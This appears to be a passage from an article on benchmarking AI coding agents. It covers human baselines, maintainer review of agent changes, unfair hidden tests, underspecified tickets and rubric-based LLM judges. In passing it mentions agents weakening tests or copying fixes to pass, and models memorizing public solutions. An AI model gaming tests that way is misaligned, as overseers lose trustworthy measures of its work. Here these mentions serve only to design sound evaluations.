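Task 8 is harder to interpret. Its whole description is a title and one sentence, which reports that a statistical resampling step "does not reweight runs". The maintainer knew what was wanted and fixed it in 20 minutes, while the contractor and every model failed. If METR had used only the maintainer as its baseline, this would have looked like a plain failure by the models. The contractor's result suggests the description may have given too little information for anyone outside the team. But contractors on these tasks sometimes had to look up the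 resampling method, so this one may just not have known enough statistics, and a single contractor's result can't show which explanation is right.

Anyone who compares an agent with "a human engineer", as in some safety thresholds, therefore has to say which engineer. Kwa and colleagues found that the models' results on these tasks were consistent with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. This makes sense because an agent, like a contractor, starts with no knowledge of the project.

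The choice of reviewer mattered too. When different maintainers scored the same changes, their scores had a correlation of 88% to 91%, compared with 50% to 60% for contractors.

### Reviewers who reject merged human work

Hidden tests don't check everything a maintainer cares about, so METR has also had people grade agents' work on public code. In its August 2025 study, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time (±19 points) on 18 tasks. METR then reviewed one of the agent's changes for each of 15 tasks and found none that a project could merge without further work.

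Only four of the 15 passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, and one got the core function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of these four mergeable. The original developers took an average of 1.3 hours to do each of the 18 tasks from scratch.

None of the four passing changes was mergeable, but this is weak evidence about passing changes in general, because the 95% confidence interval for the mergeable share runs from 0% to 60%. METR also didn't put any human changes through the same review as a control, so nobody could tell what share of human changes its reviewers would have rejected.

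A larger study that METR published in March 2026 included that control. METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents and 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The agents ran on five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR asked the maintainers to accept each change or request revisions as they normally would, but to overlook missing tests. METR didn't tell them who had written each change.

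The maintainers accepted only 32 of the 47 merged human changes, or about 68%. On average, they rated the human changes as about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably about details on which maintainers differ rather than bad work. Some may also reflect standards that have changed since the original merge.

METR treated 68% as the best score anyone could expect from these reviewers and divided the agents' results by it. For example, if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score was 34% / 0.68 = 50%. METR counted changes that failed the hidden tests as rejected. After this adjustment, the agents' scores from maintainers were on average 24.2 points lower than their hidden-test scores. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points.

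Those two gaps determine the underlying averages. The agents passed the hidden tests about 58% of the time, and maintainers would have accepted about 23% of their changes. Dividing 23% by 0.68 gives about 33%.

The 68% baseline is uncertain because it rests on 47 changes. Its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The gap would be about 15 points with a baseline of 54% and about 29 with a baseline of 80%, so there is still a gap across the interval, but the 24.2-point estimate is less precise than METR's margins suggest.

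Dividing by 68% also assumes that the maintainers were as strict with good AI changes as with good human ones. METR warns that they may have recognized some human changes, because these were already part of their projects, and may have spotted AI-written code by its style. Either would make the gap look larger than it is. On the other hand, the maintainers were lenient about missing tests, which all four passing changes in the August study would have needed.

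The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so its larger gap could as easily come from a strict maintainer as from agents doing worse on that project.

The 68% for merged human changes measures how strict the reviewers are, not how good people are at these tasks. METR says it isn't comparing AI with humans on equal terms. The human changes had already been reviewed and revised, whereas each agent had one attempt and no feedback. METR also thinks better prompting could fix many of the agents' problems with code quality. A company that grades with an LLM judge or its own engineers could have them grade merged work too, to measure how strict they are.

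### Did the hidden tests reject valid work?

METR counted every change that failed the hidden tests as rejected, which assumes that the tests never fail good work. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failed changes from 27 tasks. They found valid work on only one task, or 3.7%. OpenAI's audit earlier that year had found serious faults in 59.4% of 138 tasks from the same benchmark. The two results can both be right, although they look incompatible.

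OpenAI had picked tasks that gave o3 trouble. METR's 31 changes came from a pilot and a later check, and although they weren't a random sample either, METR doesn't describe choosing them for difficulty. They came from only three projects, none of them pylint, Django or SymPy, the sources of several of the faulty tasks described earlier.

OpenAI and METR also counted different things. OpenAI counted a task as faulty if its tests could reject a valid solution, whether or not any agent had written one. METR counted a task only if the tests had rejected a particular change that a maintainer would merge. METR's count therefore leaves out unfair tests that happened to fail bad work. It would also miss good work that an unusually strict maintainer turned down.

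The sample of 27 tasks is also small. One in 27 is compatible with a true share of 0.1% to 19%, which includes the 16.4% minimum implied by OpenAI's audit, even before allowing for the differences in counting.

METR's main finding doesn't depend on the 3.7% being exact. Even if maintainers would have merged 19% of the changes that failed the tests, the adjusted gap would still be about 12 points, down from 24. But it would be a mistake to apply the 3.7% to a much stronger agent, because flawed tasks cause a larger share of its failures. It would also be a mistake to apply it to private code, where the prompts may be worse.

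### How long people take

METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes a person. A company could similarly argue that if an engineer can do a task from its own benchmark in ten minutes, an agent should be able to do it too.

How long a task takes depends on how well the engineer knows the project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its task times apply to a new hire or freelance contractor, rather than someone who already knows the project. Human times are also noisy. In a separate analysis from March 2026, METR estimated that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length. A single two-hour attempt could easily come from a task whose true length is 40 minutes or six hours.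 When METR has no successful attempt to time, a researcher estimates the task's length, and 80% of those estimates are within a factor of four.

Failed attempts are another problem, because METR averages only the times of successful attempts and contractors could drop tasks that weren't going well. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* argues that this makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took the failures into account, and the models' time horizons rose by 28–47%.

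Even an accurate human time may be a poor guide to how hard a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared human time with difficulty for AI on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty for AI hardly rose as human time went from 2 to 30 minutes. Many tasks based on a single pull request could fall in that range for somebody who knows the code.

The grader affects these numbers too. In the March study with maintainers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by the hidden tests and about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. Both calculations used the same human times.

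A company could have a language model estimate the human effort a task takes instead of measuring it. Epoch AI used LLM judges to do this for contributions to OpenAI's Codex repository, and cautions that such estimates are imperfect. They may be good enough to sort tasks into short and long ones, but they can't reveal a missing requirement, because nobody attempts the task.

### Why private code makes baselines harder

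METR was confident that its 18 tasks from August 2025 could be solved, partly because the two projects hold all their discussions in public. Outsiders who attempt a company's tasks usually have no such record to read.

Few people are qualified to attempt the tasks. Insiders know the code, but one of them wrote the original change and another reviewed it, and both may remember the answer. If the invoicing team has five developers, excluding the author and reviewer leaves three for each task, and they may have heard about the change in a meeting or used the finished feature for months. Outsiders haven't seen the change, but they need time to learn the code, and some will fail because they never learn it well enough.

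The company also has to let outsiders see code it wants to keep secret. METR usually records contractors' screens and audio to prevent cheating, and the company would have to protect those recordings as well as the code itself. Publishing the evidence can be just as difficult. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which wasn't a coding baseline, Anthropic gave METR a high level of access but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

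METR wrote in January 2026 that building and baselining its tasks had both been "super expensive". Paying two outsiders $150 an hour each to spend four hours on each of 36 tasks would cost $43,200, not including the time needed to learn the codebase or review the results.

Lower pay can change who takes part in a study. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) say they cut pay in a METR study from $150 to $50 an hour, which they believe skewed who signed up. A bigger problem was that some developers declined because they didn't want to work without AI. Coding baselines have the same difficulty. If participants can use an agent, the result no longer shows what people can do alone, but if they can't, the engineers who agree to take part may be unusual.

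The company also has to decide whether people may ask colleagues questions, as they would in ordinary work. Forbidding questions matches the agent's situation but not the job, while allowing them means that a pass no longer shows the prompt was sufficient. A reasonable compromise is to have people write down their questions but get no answers until they submit a solution. If several engineers asked which separator the invoice export should use, that would be good evidence that the prompt should have specified it.

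### What 36 tasks can show

Small baselines also leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose that people attempt 36 private tasks, the number in Fullscript's benchmark, and pass 32. Their pass rate is 88.9%. A common way to work out the range of plausible values is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed pass rate, n is the number of tasks, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.889 and n = 36, the middle of the interval is 85.1% and the margin is 10.5 points either way, so the true pass rate on tasks of this kind could be from roughly 75% to 96%. Narrowing the margin to five points would take about 150 tasks.

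The interval reflects only the chance involved in which tasks were chosen. If one engineer attempted all 36, it doesn't account for the possibility that another would do much better or worse. It also doesn't show why the people failed the other four tasks.

Now suppose an agent passes 24 of the same 36 tasks. Its own interval runs from about 50% to 80%, which overlaps with the people's. But because both attempted the same tasks, it's better to compare them task by task:

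| | Agent passes | Agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Person passes | 22 | 10 |
| Person fails | 2 | 2 |

The people and the agent got the same result on 24 of the 36 tasks, so those tasks don't help to separate them. On the other 12, the people did better on 10 and the agent on 2. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 4% of the time. So 36 tasks can be enough to show that people do better than an agent, but give only a rough idea of how much better.

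A small benchmark can't support claims about very high reliability. METR estimates that measuring success at the 99% level would require around 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. Auditors have found so many faulty tasks in public benchmarks that, at similar rates, the broken tasks alone would determine whether a model appeared to reach 99%.

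### A minimal design

A company with a modest budget should first decide which tasks people will attempt. If they attempt only the tasks that the agent failed, the sample will contain an unusually high share of broken tasks, as OpenAI's did, and the company can't use it to estimate how people would do on the whole benchmark. If the company samples all tasks equally, it may spend most of the money on tasks that the agent passed. It's better to sample at random from both groups, take more from the failures, and correct for this when estimating the overall result.

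For example, an agent might pass 60 tasks and fail 40. Before anyone has read the tasks, the company draws 12 that the agent passed and 24 that it failed, so that nobody can leave out embarrassing tasks. People then pass 11 of the 12 and 15 of the 24. Their combined pass rate is 26 of 36, or 72%, but that gives too much weight to the tasks the agent failed. Weighting each group by its share of the benchmark gives 0.6 × 91.7% + 0.4 × 62.5% = 80%.

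The attempts could go in three stages:

1. An experienced engineer who has never seen the repository works from the agent's prompt, in the same kind of working copy, without AI help or access to the recorded fix. She submits one solution, and the hidden tests grade it.
2. If she fails, an insider who neither wrote nor reviewed the original change attempts the task under the same rules.
3. If either of them fails, two maintainers read the prompt, the tests and all the submissions, including the agent's. They don't know who wrote which. The company mixes in some merged human changes from other tasks to see how strict the maintainers are.

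The company should pay by the hour, with no bonus for finishing quickly, and allow most of a working day even for tasks that take an insider 20 minutes. Anyone who gives up should say why, because the reason may reveal a problem with the task. If an engineer found two older exports and couldn't tell which to copy, the task may have been poorly specified, whereas running out of time while learning the framework reflects the engineer's inexperience with it.

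In the example, a newcomer passed 15 of the 24 sampled failures, so those 15 probably reflect the agent's ability rather than flaws in the tasks. Insiders then try the remaining nine. If an insider passes one, the newcomer may have lacked skill or needed information missing from the prompt, and the list of questions can help show which. If the maintainers find a correct solution among the rejected submissions, the tests are faulty. The company should report any cases that stay undecided as undecided instead of adding them to the agent's failures.

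The 12 sampled passes help check whether the agent passed tasks it should have failed. When people fail one of these tasks, the maintainers should look at the agent's change for signs of a weak test or a copied fix. They should also read a few changes from tasks that both people and the agent passed, because weak tests can miss people's mistakes too.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, lists the details to report about a human baseline, and the list would work for coding as well. It covers the number of people, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and how their conditions differed from the AI's. A company could publish all of that without releasing any code. Under the standard, a company with no human baseline should explain why one wouldn't be appropriate or feasible.

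## Should an agent have to infer missing requirements?

Benchmark makers disagree about what to do when a ticket leaves out a requirement. Some hold that the prompt must state everything the tests check, because otherwise a failure may show only that the agent lacked information. In *FeatureBench*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give agents the name, import path, inputs and outputs of every function the tests call, along with a description of what it should do. They say this guarantees that a correct implementation will pass.

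Others reply that real tickets are incomplete and that working out the rest is part of a programmer's job. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* criticizes existing benchmarks for guiding models too much. Cognition's own task descriptions are a third as long as SWE-Bench Pro's, and agents have to infer the maintainer's wishes from the context a human contributor would have. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes a task in CursorBench whose entire prompt is a stack trace (the list of function calls a program prints when it crashes) and the word "fix".

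People often leave requirements out of their requests to agents. *RealSWE* (2026) compared real requests with the prompts of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. It found that 88% of the real requests stated a problem and gave little or no other information, compared with 7% of the benchmark prompts. Realistic requests lowered the scores of seven models by an average of 6.4 points. Stating the desired behaviour and the reason for the change helped significantly, but giving steps to reproduce the problem didn't measurably help.

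Such a drop is hard to interpret, though. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Guess, Just Ask* that when a prompt is vague and the agent can't question the user, a failure could come from weak coding or from misunderstanding the request. It could also come from a test that rejects a reasonable reading of the request. To tell these apart, we need to know where the agent could have found the missing information.

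### Where the missing requirement can be found

If the invoicing software's older exports use semicolons, an agent can infer the separator from the code. It can also infer such details from older tests, documentation and version history, if it has access to them.

If the invoice export is the company's first, an agent can find out which separator to use only by asking the people who answer customers' emails. It has made a mistake if it could have asked them and didn't. If it has nobody to ask, it can only guess and say that it guessed, and saying so earns no credit on hidden tests.

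An agent has no way to infer the function name `export_invoices_csv`. Nobody knew it until the developer wrote the function, and a colleague asked beforehand would probably have said that any name was fine. Aggarwal and Hu give a real example from Django. The fix requested in the issue is for a template filter to join an ordinary string to a "lazy" one, whose text Django works out only when needed. But the tests also require that two lazy integers can be added with a plus sign, so a programmer who makes only the requested fix will fail them.

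When a ticket leaves out a requirement, failing to meet it is still evidence about the agent unless the agent had no way to find out the requirement. Whether it had a way depends on the benchmark as well as the ticket, because an agent that can't ask questions can't get an answer that any colleague could have given.

Agents often seem to fail over details that the task left open. Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests they had flagged as unfair in SWE-bench Verified. Of 2,186 failed changes by leading agents, 61% passed the looser tests. Some of those may be bad changes that passed because the new tests were too loose. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed changes on those tasks also passed. The difference still suggests that many agents on the flagged tasks had failed only because they chose differently from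 the original developer.

### What Scale added to its prompts

Spec inference means working out unstated requirements from the code, its history and its conventions. Agents do it to solve tasks, and benchmark makers do it beforehand to repair prompts, with the advantage of seeing the tests and the reference fix.

SWE-Bench Pro is the best-documented case of such repairs. Its prompts have up to three parts, which Deng and colleagues describe:

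- The problem statement explains what is wrong or wanted. Scale's writers drew on the original issue, commits and pull request, rewrote the material in the style of an issue and filled in missing information.
- The requirements are a list of details based on the hidden tests and the reference fix. If a test checks for an exact error message, for example, the list includes that message.
- The interface gives the names, locations, inputs and outputs of any new or changed classes and functions that the tests use.

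In one Open Library task, the agent has to fetch a book's details from Google Books when Amazon has none. The problem statement gives the reason for this. The requirements add the web address for one of the requests, ten fields that each record must contain, and an instruction to log a warning and skip the book if Google returns several matches.

Without the requirements and interface, Claude Opus 4.1's score fell from 22.7% to 8.2%, much as GPT-5's did. Deng and colleagues blame false rejections, because agents with less guidance write more varied solutions and the tests accept only a few of them. This probably explains much of the drop, but the experiment can't show how much. It removed arbitrary names, behaviour that a good programmer might have inferred and hints about where to edit all at once, and losing any of these would lower the score.

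Many tasks remained unfair even with the additions. Aggarwal and Hu's two judges read the requirements and interface along with the tests, and still flagged 35% of the public tasks. They gave 115 of the 258 flagged tasks the worst score, which is for tests that check how the developer wrote the fix.

One reason is that the writers could miss a requirement or copy it wrongly, as with the extra space in the other Open Library task. Another is that some requirements can't be stated without revealing the solution, so when Scale revised the benchmark, Dan and colleagues discarded tasks whose tests depended on how the reference fix happened to be written.

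### How a repaired prompt can leak the solution

Dan and colleagues' rule was that the prompt must state any behaviour that the reference fix adds and a hidden test checks, but must not state how the fix achieves it. The old prompt for a task from the email app Tutanota broke this rule by specifying a change to the error handling around a particular call to a decryption function, which gave away most of the solution. The new prompt specifies which error the app should report when decryption fails, and the agent has to find where to make the change.

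The rule is harder to apply than it sounds. Deng and colleagues write that their requirements never leak solutions. The Google Books requirements contain no code, but they name four files to change, a list in one file that needs a new entry, and a function to create in another. In an unfamiliar repository, finding those places is much of the work. Scale's own reviewers also disagreed about leaks. Its engineers rejected 45 of the audits' flags, 26 of which were for prompts said to give away part of the solution.

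Scale checked its repairs by having a second engineer work from the new prompt alone. This can't detect whether a prompt gives away too much of the solution, because an engineer would pass easily if the prompt contained all of it. Higher scores can't rule out a leak either. In one group of 27 tasks with repaired prompts, every configuration had failed 18 before the repair, and all the frontier systems solved 15 afterwards. We would expect this if the agents had lacked a necessary detail, but also if the new prompt told them too much.

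Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks in the whole revised benchmark. It may have memorized some of the solutions, since the original fixes are public and older than the model. But the best agents seem able to build nearly everything in this set when the requirements are fully written down. This is a strong argument for leaving agents something to infer, because fully specified tasks of this difficulty no longer distinguish between the best agents.

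### SWE-RPG and the stage where agents go wrong

In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often agents fail because they miss an unstated requirement. They built 163 tasks from 31 open-source Python and Java projects and kept the original requests.

To identify requirements missing from the requests, the researchers first interviewed ten experienced engineers about the information they need before starting work. They used the responses to define six categories of missing requirement, including the intended behaviour, interfaces and naming conventions. AI agents then read each task's request, repository and merged pull request, and wrote questions and answers about anything important that the request left implicit. Another agent checked the answers for supporting evidence, and two of the researchers reviewed them. The tasks have an average of 4.5 answers each.

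One task comes from OpenRefine, a data-cleaning program. A user reports that importing a tab-separated file removes spaces from the ends of values, even with trimming switched off. The task implicitly requires the fix to leave CSV import unchanged.

The researchers also wrote a plan for each task and checked that an agent could follow it to produce code equivalent to the reference fix. They then ran three coding agents with six models each, twice per task. The average success rate was 31.5%. For every failed run, GPT-5.6 Sol compared the record of the agent's work with the answers and the plan. It assigned the failure to the earliest stage where the agent went wrong: requirements, planning, coding or something else, such as a timeout. On a sample of 50 failures, it chose the same stage as human reviewers 46 times.

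Depending on the agent and model, between 24.5% and 46.0% of all runs failed at the requirements stage. As a share of failed runs, the figures are higher. Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, solved 39.3% of its tasks and failed at the requirements stage on 40.5%, which is two-thirds of its failures.

But these figures don't distinguish failures by weak agents from failures caused by requirements that no agent could have found. The answers came partly from the merged pull request, which the agents never saw, and the evidence for an answer could come from there too. If the invoice task were in SWE-RPG, one of its answers might be that the values need semicolons, with the reference fix as evidence. The judge could then attribute an agent's failure to requirements even if no older export used semicolons. The judge's agreement with human reviewers shows that it assigns failures to stages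 much as people do, but not that the agent could have found the requirement.

Some of the other results hint at each explanation. Agents were best at recovering the intended behaviour, and weaker on interfaces, code structure and data formats. Codex, for instance, covered only 42% of the points about structure and naming. A developer's arbitrary choices are most likely to fall into these categories, so some of the missed requirements may have been impossible to recover. (Agents may also just be careless about conventions.)

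However, Codex with the same DeepSeek model solved 40.5% of tasks, almost as many as Claude Code, but failed at the requirements stage on only 26.4%. More of its failures were in coding. If a requirement can't be recovered, neither agent can find it, so Claude Code may have missed requirements that it could have found. Or the judge may have read the two agents' records differently, since the agents don't necessarily write down the same amount about what they understood.

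One fairly inexpensive test would be to have several engineers answer SWE-RPG's questions using only the request and the base commit, and cite the file that settles each one. If none of them could find evidence for an answer, missing it shouldn't count against an agent.

### Letting the agent ask

Some benchmarks let the agent ask about missing requirements. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) adapted 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro so that each had three to five gaps, such as a missing value or two conflicting instructions. The gaps had to be ones the agent could not fill by searching the code or guessing. The agent can send questions to a tool, which returns the missing information if the question is about one of the gaps and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant.

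The table shows how four models from early 2026 did, with up to three attempts at each task.

| Model | Solved with all the information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |

These failures count against the agents, because they could have asked for the missing information and the same models usually succeeded when they had it. But the middle column understates how good they were at asking, because an agent has to fill every gap to pass. An agent with a 35% chance of asking about each of four gaps would, if the chances were independent, ask about all four only 1.5% of the time.

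Agents may also fail to use the answers they get. In *ICAE-Bench*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) had agents build entire programs from a short, vague request and let them ask a simulated user up to 16 questions. They first wrote a complete specification for each program, then removed details and stored them as records for the simulated user to answer from, so every missing requirement could be recovered by asking. GPT-5.5 recovered more of these requirements than Claude Opus 4.8 (73.7% against 69.6%) but passed slightly fewer test cases (37.2% against 38.2%).

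On a smaller set of 50 tasks, Peng and colleagues put all the stored answers into the prompt, so the agent didn't need to ask anything. Four of the six models still did worse than with the original specification, although both versions contained the same requirements. Performance seems to depend on whether the information is in one coherent document or in scattered answers. This is relevant to companies because the details of a real ticket are often spread over a long comment thread.

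*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures an agent's understanding of a client's requirements separately from its coding. Its 100 tasks are based on paid freelance projects. After an agent has finished questioning a simulated client, one copy of it builds the software and another answers questions about what the client wants. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% for understanding and delivered working software on 67% of the projects. The two figures use different scales, because partly right answers earn half marks while a project must pass every test. Still, a company could use the method to check whether an agent that wrote commas had learned about the semicolon requirement.

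However, simulated users aren't much like real colleagues. Chen and colleagues gave theirs different personalities and found that models' results varied substantially between them. Expert users resolved questions in a few exchanges, while vague ones took many and revealed little. A simulated user can also know too much. If a company wrote the simulated user's answers from the reference fix, the agent could ask for the name of the export function and get `export_invoices_csv`, which no colleague could have told it at the time. The simulated user should know only what somebody at the company knew when the ticket was written.

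### The invoice task under three prompts

Return to the version of the invoice task in which the payments and customers exports use semicolons. The company could give the agent any of these prompts:

1. The original ticket: "Add CSV export to the invoices page."
2. The ticket plus the behaviour: "Separate the values with semicolons."
3. The ticket plus the function name: "Put the export in a function called `export_invoices_csv` in `invoices/export.py`. It takes a list of invoices and returns the file's text."

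The test determines what each score measures. The original hidden test imports the function by name and checks for semicolons. A fairer test would click the new button and check the downloaded file.

| Prompt | What a pass requires under the original test | What a pass requires under the fairer test |
|---|---|---|
| Original ticket | Guessing the function's name and location, and finding the separator | Finding the separator in the older exports and building the feature |
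| Ticket plus behaviour | Guessing the function's name and location | Building the feature |
| Ticket plus function name | Finding the separator and building the feature | The same |

With the original test, nearly every agent would score about zero on the first two prompts, however good it was. Adding the behaviour clarifies the task but doesn't raise the score while the name is missing. The third prompt makes the score meaningful and still leaves the agent to infer the separator, which the name and location don't reveal.

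If the older exports didn't exist, the third prompt would also have to state the separator, or the agent would need somebody to ask.

This suggests a compromise between the two sides of the dispute. A prompt should include any arbitrary details that the tests depend on. If those details would give away the solution, the test should be changed instead. The prompt can leave out behaviour that the code makes clear, but whoever leaves it out should write down where the agent could have found it.

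### Scores at several levels of detail

An owner who has written all these versions of the prompts can run the same agent on each and compare the results. Suppose the invoicing company does this with 100 tasks, adding information at each step:

| What the agent gets | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| The original ticket | 30 |
| The names that the tests use, as well | 48 |
| Somebody to ask, as well | 55 |
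| All the required behaviour, as well | 80 |

The names alone add 18 passes. On those tasks, the agent could do the work from the ticket and the code but needed a name it had no way of knowing. Asking adds seven more. The last step adds 25, on tasks where the agent could build what the company wanted but hadn't found out what that was.

The scores can't show whether the agent should have found the missing requirements in those 25 tasks, so the company checks its notes on where each one was recorded. For 15 tasks the evidence was in the code, and for six the simulated user would have answered a question about it. The agent can fairly be blamed for these 21 failures. For the other four, the requirement appeared only in the reference fix, so the original failures provide no evidence about the agent. Weak coding, a faulty test or a broken environment could explain the 20 tasks that the agent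 fails even with full instructions.

Real results won't be this tidy. An agent may pass a task once and fail it the next time, so the company needs several runs at each level. A leak in the fullest prompts would make the last step look too large. More information also doesn't always help. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, some models' scores didn't rise steadily as the initial request became more detailed.

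The company also has to choose which score to put first. If its engineers write one-line tickets and expect finished work, the score of 48 is closest to what they would experience, because the function's name doesn't matter in real use. The score of 80 is more relevant to a team that writes careful specifications.

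## Can several judges replace a single set of tests?

An LLM judge that reads each change could accept correct solutions that a strict set of tests would reject. It also wouldn't need to run the code, which would help a company that can no longer rebuild the environments its old changes ran in.

Judges can also be too strict, as Shahidi and colleagues found with one that compared each change with the reference fix. Newer systems give the judge a rubric, a weighted checklist of what a correct change must do. Some owners also plan to use a panel of judges, so the others can outvote one that makes a mistake.

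### From a repository to a score

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, tested rubric grading on SWE-bench Verified. Their method has four steps:

1. A model, in most of their tests Claude Sonnet 4.5, explores a copy of the repository from before the fix. It can search the code and read the existing tests, but it can't see the reference fix, the hidden tests or the version history.
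2. It writes a checklist of about 20 items and gives each a weight from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (essential). The items cover where the change edits the code, whether it meets the issue's requirements, whether it avoids cheats such as weakening the tests, and whether it should run properly.
3. A separate judge, GPT-5, reads the issue, the checklist and an agent's final change. It answers yes or no to each item, without knowing who wrote the change or seeing how the agent worked.
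4. The score is the total weight of the items with a yes, divided by the total weight of all the items.

Writing a checklist cost about 25 cents per task, and grading a change against it cost about a third of a cent.

Here is a possible rubric for the version of the invoice task where the older exports use semicolons. Two agents have each written a function called `invoices_to_csv`, one using commas and the other semicolons.

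| Item | Weight | Change with commas | Change with semicolons |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invoices page has a button that downloads a CSV file | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| The file lists every invoice's number, customer and amount | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| The file uses the same separator as the older exports | 3 | No | Yes |
| The older exports still work as before | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| The change includes a test | 1 | No | No |
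| **Score** | | 8/12 = 0.67 | 11/12 = 0.92 |

The original hidden test fails both changes because neither has a function called `export_invoices_csv`. The rubric gives the better change a higher score. But a rubric can be too strict in the same way as a test. If its writer had seen the reference fix and added the function's name as another essential item, the semicolon version would drop to 11/15, or 0.73.

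This happens in practice even when the rubric writer hasn't seen the fix. The reference fixes all pass the hidden tests, but they averaged only 0.82 on Claude Sonnet 4.5's rubrics. Raghavendra and colleagues found that the rubrics were sometimes too specific about where the code should be changed.

### Agreement with the tests

Raghavendra and colleagues graded attempts by Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model, to see whether rubric scores match test results. When one attempt passed the tests and another failed, the passing one got the higher rubric score about 89% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

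They also used rubrics to choose the best of 16 attempts at each task by a related model, Qwen3-Coder. The chosen attempts solved 54.2% of the tasks. Random choice solved 39.6% and perfect choice would have solved 65.6%, so the rubrics achieved a little over half of the possible gain. Choosing with tests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written for the purpose solved 49.0%.

Some changes passed the hidden tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. In a sample of 100 tasks, 54% of the rubric items behind these low scores pointed to a plausible problem, such as a fix that missed the root cause. The other 46% were redundant, too specific or otherwise unhelpful. However, GPT-5 both marked the items as failed and did this sorting, so it may have been biased towards its own verdicts.

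Faros, a company that compares coding agents on its customers' own past work, has published similar checks of its rubrics. Across several repositories in SWE-bench Verified, its judge ranked a passing change above a failing one for the same task 75% to 86% of the time. Running the judge again typically moved a score by only 0.02, so the judge is consistent, but it could be making the same mistakes every time.

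### When the judge likes a change that failed

Changes that fail the tests but that a judge rates highly are the most useful cases for finding unfair tests. Faros' *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first* describes an investigation of 152 such changes. Faros ran its judge on several hundred changes from about 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks and selected every change that failed the tests but scored above the average for changes that passed.

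Faros reviewed about a dozen cases by hand to choose categories, and a language model then sorted all 152 cases into them. The model's input for each case was the change, the reference fix, the task, the test results and the judge's answers.

| What the model found | Share of the 152 |
|---|---|
| Near miss: mostly right, but something incidental broke it | 47% |
| Valid solution with a different design from the reference fix | 23% |
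| Mechanical breakage that the judge should have noticed | 12% |
| Incomplete work or a stub (placeholder code) | 9% |
| Did what was asked but broke something else | 7% |
| Faulty rubric | 1% |

Faros also scored each task's reference fix on the same rubric, as a control. If the reference fix scored badly, the rubric's criteria were probably wrong, so Faros blamed the rubric for the disagreement. It rejected two rubrics for this reason. But a high score for the reference fix doesn't show that the rubric can detect bad work. A rubric whose only item was "adds an export button" would give full marks to both the invoice developer's fix and the version with commas. The before-and-after check also tries an empty change. A rubric needs to be tested on at least that, and preferably on some plausible wrong changes too.

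Faros concludes that about three-quarters of the disagreements show the graded score working as intended, and that about a fifth are the judge's mistakes. That reading is generous, because the three-quarters include near misses, which don't work but which the judge rated above the average working change. Partial credit is reasonable for a change that needs one more line, but a company that wants to know how often an agent delivers working code should count it as a failure. The boundary between near misses and mechanical breakages is also unclear, since Faros gives broken imports as an example of both.

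The 23%, about 35 changes, are the cases where the tests seem to have been unfair. The true number could be higher or lower, because a language model made the decisions and Faros doesn't report having people check them. Faros also sells this kind of grading, so it benefits when tests look unreliable. The study examined only failures with high scores, so it doesn't cover wrong changes that the tests passed.

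Faros tried to detect broken tasks by looking for disagreement between the judge and the tests, but reports that this didn't work. The two often disagreed on sound tasks too, because a near miss fails the tests but can still score well with the judge. Comparing several attempts at the same task helped more. If agents write different but reasonable solutions and all of them fail the tests, a reviewer has good reason to suspect the tests.

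### Preferring one style of code

A later Faros study, *The effort halo*, suggests that some of the high scores for failed changes came from the judge's preferences. It covered 217 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that seven models had all attempted. Each model's failed changes scored between 0.68 and 0.87 on average. A model that solved 16% of the tasks got higher scores for its failures than one that solved 33%. Better models would be expected to come closer to passing when they fail, as was broadly true in an earlier set of six models.

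The difference remained when Faros considered only changes that passed none of a task's tests. (A broken import can make even a good change fail every test. But on SWE-bench Verified, where Faros had full test logs, such mechanical problems explained only about 1% of the high-scoring failures.)

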